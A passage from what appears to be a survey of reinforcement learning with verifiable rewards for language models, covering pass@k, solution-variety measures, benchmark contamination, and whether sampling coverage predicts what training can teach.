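where n is the number of outputs and s_j is the number in cluster j. Each term is the usual pass@k estimate with one cluster's outputs counted as the only successes. For example, suppose six of ten outputs are correct. Pass@5 is 100% however they are grouped, since only four outputs failed. If all six belong to one cluster, UCC@5 is 1. If they form clusters of four, one and one, it is 0.976 + 0.5 + 0.5, or about 1.98.

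Lee and colleagues found nearly equal coverage but unequal variety when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and with GPG, a related algorithm. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 was 64.4% for GRPO and 64.3% for GPG, and pass@1 was also almost the same. But UCC@256 averaged about 14 for GRPO and 42 for GPG, and it was higher for GPG on all six benchmarks.

The absolute counts are harder to interpret. QUATRO, the team's own training method, reached a UCC@256 of 97 on MATH500, but a typical competition problem is unlikely to have 97 essentially different solutions that a small model could find. Clusters based on shared words probably separate many outputs that use the same method. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a somewhat more mathematical measure, the share of expressions in a correct output that are unique among the correct outputs for that problem.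 On this measure, methods that simply raise entropy did not reliably make correct solutions more varied.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid text similarity by using tasks where a program can identify each solution. In one, the model must colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points match, and each valid colouring counts as a separate solution. They also point out that a count of distinct solutions rises with accuracy. In the earlier example with ten equally likely solutions, raising p from 0.5 to 1 increases the expected number in eight attempts from 3.4 to 5.7, although the model favours none of them more than before.

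They therefore measure the chance that two correct outputs contain different solutions. If q_c is the share of correct outputs that use solution c, this chance is

1 − the sum over c of q_c².

The measure of solution variety is 0 for a model that always uses one solution and 0.9 for a model that spreads its correct outputs evenly over ten, regardless of p, the probability that a single output is correct. Training Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR algorithms on five kinds of task lowered the measure in 14 of the 15 combinations.

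Some of the strongest models show very little variety on these tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured each of 128 graphs correctly in all eight attempts, but produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings per graph. In a separate test with 512 attempts per problem, it still missed most of the known solutions in several kinds of task. Its pass@k on the graphs is perfect at every k up to 8 and does not reflect the fact that the model nearly always returns the same colouring for a given graph. Repeated sampling from the same prompt cannot show whether the model could find a different colouring if the prompt asked for one.

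## Testing a claimed skill with fresh problems and with training

If a base model's rare successes come from a latent skill, that skill should carry over to new problems of the same kind, and a modest amount of training should make it reliable.

### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when its problems or answers appear in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer that it cannot work out. Even weak recall can raise pass@k when k is large, because a problem counts as solved if any one of the k samples is correct.

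Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for contamination by giving models the first 60% of each problem and checking whether greedy decoding reproduced the rest word for word.

| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
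| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two sets appeared after the Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, but to only 2.0% of the shortened LiveMathBench problems. Memorization is by far the best explanation for the MATH-500 result, because the missing text usually contains something needed to solve the problem.

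This affects the evidence for the crossover but doesn't overturn it, since Yue and colleagues relied mainly on Qwen2.5 models and on several of these benchmarks. An RLVR model starts with the same memorised answers as its base model, so contamination favours the base model only if training makes some of those answers harder to recall. A model that has memorised a problem may also be able to solve it without recalling the answer.

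### Changing the numbers or generating new problems

Researchers can avoid contamination by using problems released after the model, changing the numbers in old problems, or having a program generate new ones. Changing the numbers is the most direct test of a single rare success because the problem still requires the same method, but a memorised answer would be wrong.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts. A researcher could write 20 versions of the problem with different numbers and draw 50 outputs for each, instead of drawing another 1,000 for the original. If the success rate carries over, the model should produce about ten correct answers, spread over about eight versions. If it has only memorised the original answer, it should produce almost none.

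When k is large, pass@k can stay nearly the same even if the model does much worse on new versions of a problem. If the success rate p falls from 2% on the original problem to 0.2% on the new versions, pass@256 falls from 99% to 40%, but pass@2,048 is at least 98% on both.

A drop in score may mean that the model had memorised the original answer, or that the new numbers make the arithmetic harder. In this example the model still sometimes solves the new versions, so the drop does not show that it lacks the skill. If the score stays about the same, a memorised answer is unlikely, but the model could still be guessing among a few possible answers or using a faulty method that happens to give the right answer for any numbers.

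Wu, Zhang and colleagues studied training with RandomCalculation, a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of a given length and tested it on 300 others. Because the answers are often long decimals, they gave partial reward for close answers. With correct rewards, the trained model's average reward exceeded the best reward among 16 outputs from the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not reach that level. The team suggests that Qwen learned to apply its accurate single-step arithmetic to longer calculations. Sixteen outputs are too few to show whether the starting model could have done as well with more attempts.

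Starting models also reached high coverage at large k on other generated problems, such as graph colouring and OMEGA's probability problems, and memorised answers are unlikely to explain this. Guessing could still explain the OMEGA results, but it is a much less plausible explanation for valid colourings of large graphs.

### Does pass@k predict the result of training?

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this question. Developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning and assume that the version with the best pass@1 will also be best afterwards. To test this, the team fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct in many ways, applied GRPO to each version, and measured average pass@1 on seven mathematics benchmarks.

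They compared three predictors: pass@1 and pass@64, both measured before reinforcement learning, and the loss on held-out worked solutions, which rises when a model overfits its fine-tuning data. The table gives each predictor's Spearman correlation with the final score, where 1 means that the predictor ranks the versions in exactly the right order.

| Model | What differed between versions | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Held-out loss |
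|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Amount of data and length of fine-tuning | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Amount of data and length of fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Llama3-8B | Choice of worked solutions | 0.69 | 0.94 | not comparable |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Choice of worked solutions | 0.70 | 0.98 | not comparable |

Pass@64 ranked the versions much better than pass@1 did. Held-out loss did almost as well as pass@64 in the first two comparisons, and it predicted Mistral's actual scores better, explaining 79% of their variation compared with 57% for pass@64. The team could not use held-out loss to compare different sets of worked solutions, because each set has its own typical loss.

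The exception was Qwen3-4B, where fine-tuning greatly improved scores but not results after reinforcement learning, so Kang and colleagues left it out of the correlations. The high correlations therefore describe two models for which the choice of fine-tuning affected results after reinforcement learning.

Smaller studies give less support for using pass@k to predict results after reinforcement learning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that large-k scores did not always rank fine-tuning methods in the same order as their results after reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found no significant correlation at any k between accuracy after fine-tuning and accuracy after GRPO.

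*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) applied GRPO to versions of a 1-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its pretraining. Versions with a higher pass@k before GRPO generally had a higher pass@k after it. This is weak evidence about latent skill, because longer pretraining could raise both scores. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same text started with higher accuracy on MATH but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics to the smaller model's pretraining produced larger gains.

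Predicting the final score is also easier than predicting the improvement, since a model that starts ahead tends to finish ahead. A stricter test is to predict which problems will improve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* ran this test on two models of 1.5 billion parameters, using 18 versions with further training. It covered problems that the starting model solved in 1 to 25 of 256 attempts. A problem's starting success rate correlated with its average gain at only 0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other. Independent runs agreed closely enough that a perfect predictor could have reached a correlation above 0.9.

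The success rate of a larger model from the same family was a better predictor, at 0.52 and 0.45. The best predictor of a single new run's gains was the gains of another trained version of the same model. Pass@k can therefore help choose between versions of a model, but among problems that a model rarely solves, a somewhat higher success rate is a weak predictor of which ones it will learn to solve with training.

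### Deciding whether a model is ready for RLVR

Readiness checks apply the same idea in practice. If a model almost never succeeds, developers first fine-tune it on worked solutions. In the health-records check by Lin and colleagues, pass@12 explained 91% of the variation in gains, but the check covered only seven categories of medical calculation, so the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 51% to 99%.

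The starting model had 3 billion parameters. The table shows its accuracy on four of the categories before training and after three kinds of training.

| Category | Before training | RLVR only | About 2,000 worked solutions | Worked solutions, then RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurements | 15.8% | 86.3% | 49.2% | 81.3% |
| Dates | 1.7% | 35.0% | 55.0% | 53.3% |
| Severity scores | 8.8% | 7.5% | 16.3% | 18.8% |
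| Drug dosage | 7.5% | 7.5% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Pass@12 was 3.4% for dosage and 10.0% for severity, the two categories that gained nothing from RLVR alone. The team chose k = 12 because GRPO drew 12 outputs per problem, so pass@12 is the share of groups with at least one success at the start of training. This makes it a sensible readiness check, because it measures how often training will have a correct answer to reinforce. Its usefulness for this purpose has little to do with skill, since GRPO also rewards lucky answers.

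*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) used pass@k and output length to choose when to stop fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning eventually collapsed when it started from the version fine-tuned for one pass through the data or the version fine-tuned for 16. The team therefore used the eight-pass version, even though the 16-pass version had a higher pass@1. Ni and colleagues used pass@k to choose a generation order for diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens in any order. They used left-to-right generation for GRPO because it had better coverage at large k.

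Fixed cut-offs for predicting whether training will work are harder to defend. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that reinforcement learning will probably fail if pass@1 is below 5%. But the date calculations started at 1.7% and reached 35%. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, a version trained on only 4 billion tokens improved from about 2% to 18% on GSM8K, although some runs on early versions failed and the reported scores exclude them.

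### High coverage that training does not convert

Yue and colleagues define the sampling efficiency gap as the base model's pass@256 minus the RLVR model's pass@1. They treat the base model's coverage as the most that training could achieve, so a gap of zero would mean the trained model solves on its first attempt everything the base model solves in 256. On the Omni-MATH test problems, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six algorithms they tried, and they conclude that current algorithms are far from optimal.

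Weak training is one possible reason. Yue and colleagues measured the gap on problems outside the training set, so closing it would also require the model to apply what it learned to new problems. A large gap can remain even after a big improvement. If training raises p on a problem from 1% to 25%, the gap is still 67 points.

The other possibility is that the base model's coverage includes guesses, memorised answers and flawed solutions, which training may be unable to turn into a reliable method. The gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right. A more informative test would be to grade the base model's rare successes before training, then compare the model's improvement on problems where it had a sound solution with its improvement on problems where it had only a flawed one.

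Training can also give poor results when coverage is high. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for 1 to 5.8 passes through a set of programming solutions, then applied the same GRPO training to each. Before GRPO, every version had a pass@64 of 90% to 93%, and the version with the most fine-tuning had the highest pass@1. The highest pass@10 reached during GRPO was 80.6% for the version with the least fine-tuning and 48.1% for the one with the most.

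They attribute this to low entropy. The heavily fine-tuned model produced very similar outputs, so all eight outputs in a group often received the same reward, which gave GRPO no learning signal. This happens more than half the time once the chance that a single output is correct falls below 8.3%. In one run, the most heavily fine-tuned version's pass@1 fell to 2.0% by step 200. The best pass@10 had a correlation of 0.69 with entropy before GRPO and −0.75 with pass@1.

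The size of the effect is uncertain. Those scores come from 20 outputs on each of 40 problems. When Aphale and Liu drew 128 outputs per problem after training, the same two versions scored 59.7% and 55.3% on pass@10, a much smaller difference. All five versions had lower pass@10 than before GRPO. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B did not show the reversal, and its versions all finished between 84% and 88%. For the Qwen model, the failure is stronger evidence about the training than about whether the model could write the programs.

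### Training that succeeds after sampling finds almost nothing

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) built a task whose component skills are known. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Each test problem combines the two operations in a sequence of two to four steps. The verifier checks every intermediate result, so a lucky final answer does not count.

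Qu fine-tuned three small models in different ways, then applied the same GRPO training. Each cell shows pass@64 before GRPO and pass@1 after it.

| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| One operation, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| One operation, then 300 combined examples | 3.3% → 17.2% | 2.0% → 23.4% | 9.3% → 39.9% |
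| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, then 100 combined examples | 18.0% → 45.2% | 63.3% → 97.9% | 7.3% → 31.1% |

Wherever GRPO worked, the trained model did better with one attempt than the starting model had done with 64. Gemma went from no observed successes on the test problems to a success rate of almost 48%. Before training, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, so GRPO may have had a few successes to build on. The two Qwen models could also perform each operation almost perfectly, but they never learned to combine the operations during training.

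In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) study how many successes training needs. They trained very small language models on a puzzle game in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. Before reinforcement learning, they calculated how many groups of attempts would contain at least one successful switch. This number is the sum of pass@k for that action over all groups, where k is the group size.

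The share of runs that learned to switch rose with the expected number of successful groups, from one in ten at about 10 groups to half at about 35 and nine in ten at about 80. One kind of switch was so rare that no run learned it with the normal training budget, but 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times as much training. A model that learned to switch usually did so everywhere, including in situations where it had not tried switching during training.

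The same calculation applies to the GRPO run by Yue and colleagues, which used about 57,600 groups of eight outputs. If one missing skill had a success probability of 0.0001 on every problem, the run would produce a success on any particular problem only about 2% of the time, but about 46 groups across the whole run would contain one. That might be enough to learn the skill if success on one problem helped with the others. The threshold of 35 is only illustrative, because it comes from a toy game and changes with the training method. The calculation still shows why a failed training run is weak evidence that a skill is absent unless researchers know how many successes occurred during training.

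### Controls for teaching

A training test also has the opposite weakness, because training can teach a skill the model lacked. Accuracy on the dosage questions rose from 7.5% to 75% after fine-tuning on worked solutions, but the training data contained the knowledge needed for every test question. The model most likely learned the conversions from those examples.

Using very few examples limits how much training can teach. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* fine-tuned a model on eight corrupted examples that kept the form of a solution without its reasoning. After GRPO, the model reached 69.3%, better than with GRPO alone. Eight such examples can show a model how to lay out an answer but can hardly teach it mathematics. The GRPO training could still have taught it something.

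Gains from training with a small number of good solutions are harder to interpret. When Cai and colleagues added a few teacher solutions before each round of GRPO, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. The models may have learned new methods from the solutions. They may also have started using methods they had already learned, since the teacher was instructed to include self-checking and several approaches to each problem. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on solutions written in the same style for unrelated problems would help separate these effects.

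Random rewards are a related control because they carry no information about which answers are right. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 but gave no reliable improvement on generated arithmetic. Much of the gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the chat template, the standard formatting around a prompt, since the starting model already scored much better without it. They attribute the remaining difference between the two tests mainly to memorised problems. However, the tests also differed in the kind of problem and in how correctness was rewarded, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memorisation.

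Before crediting training with a new skill, researchers should test the starting model with a suitable prompt and enough tokens to finish its answers. *What Outcome RL Buys* found that where the starting model often ran out of tokens, 82% of the change in pass@1 came from changes in how often models finished their answers. Researchers should also test the trained model without any help it had during training. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* reports that when models had trained with half of the solution as a hint, removing the hint lowered pass@8 on the same training problems by about 27% for one model and 11% for another.

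The most useful control is a weaker model that receives the same training. In Qu's experiment, training on 100 examples that combined two operations gave all three models some success when they already knew both operations, and none when they knew only one. This is good evidence that the examples drew on skills the stronger versions already had. With 300 examples, the weaker versions began to succeed too, so training should count as modest only if the weaker model still fails after it.

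Testing a model on new problems after training is another way to check a claimed skill. Lin and colleagues separated medical questions whose formulas appeared in the training data from those whose formulas did not. Their fully trained model improved strongly on the first group but did worse on risk and severity questions with unfamiliar formulas. Training had improved its use of particular formulas without giving it a general ability to calculate medical scores.
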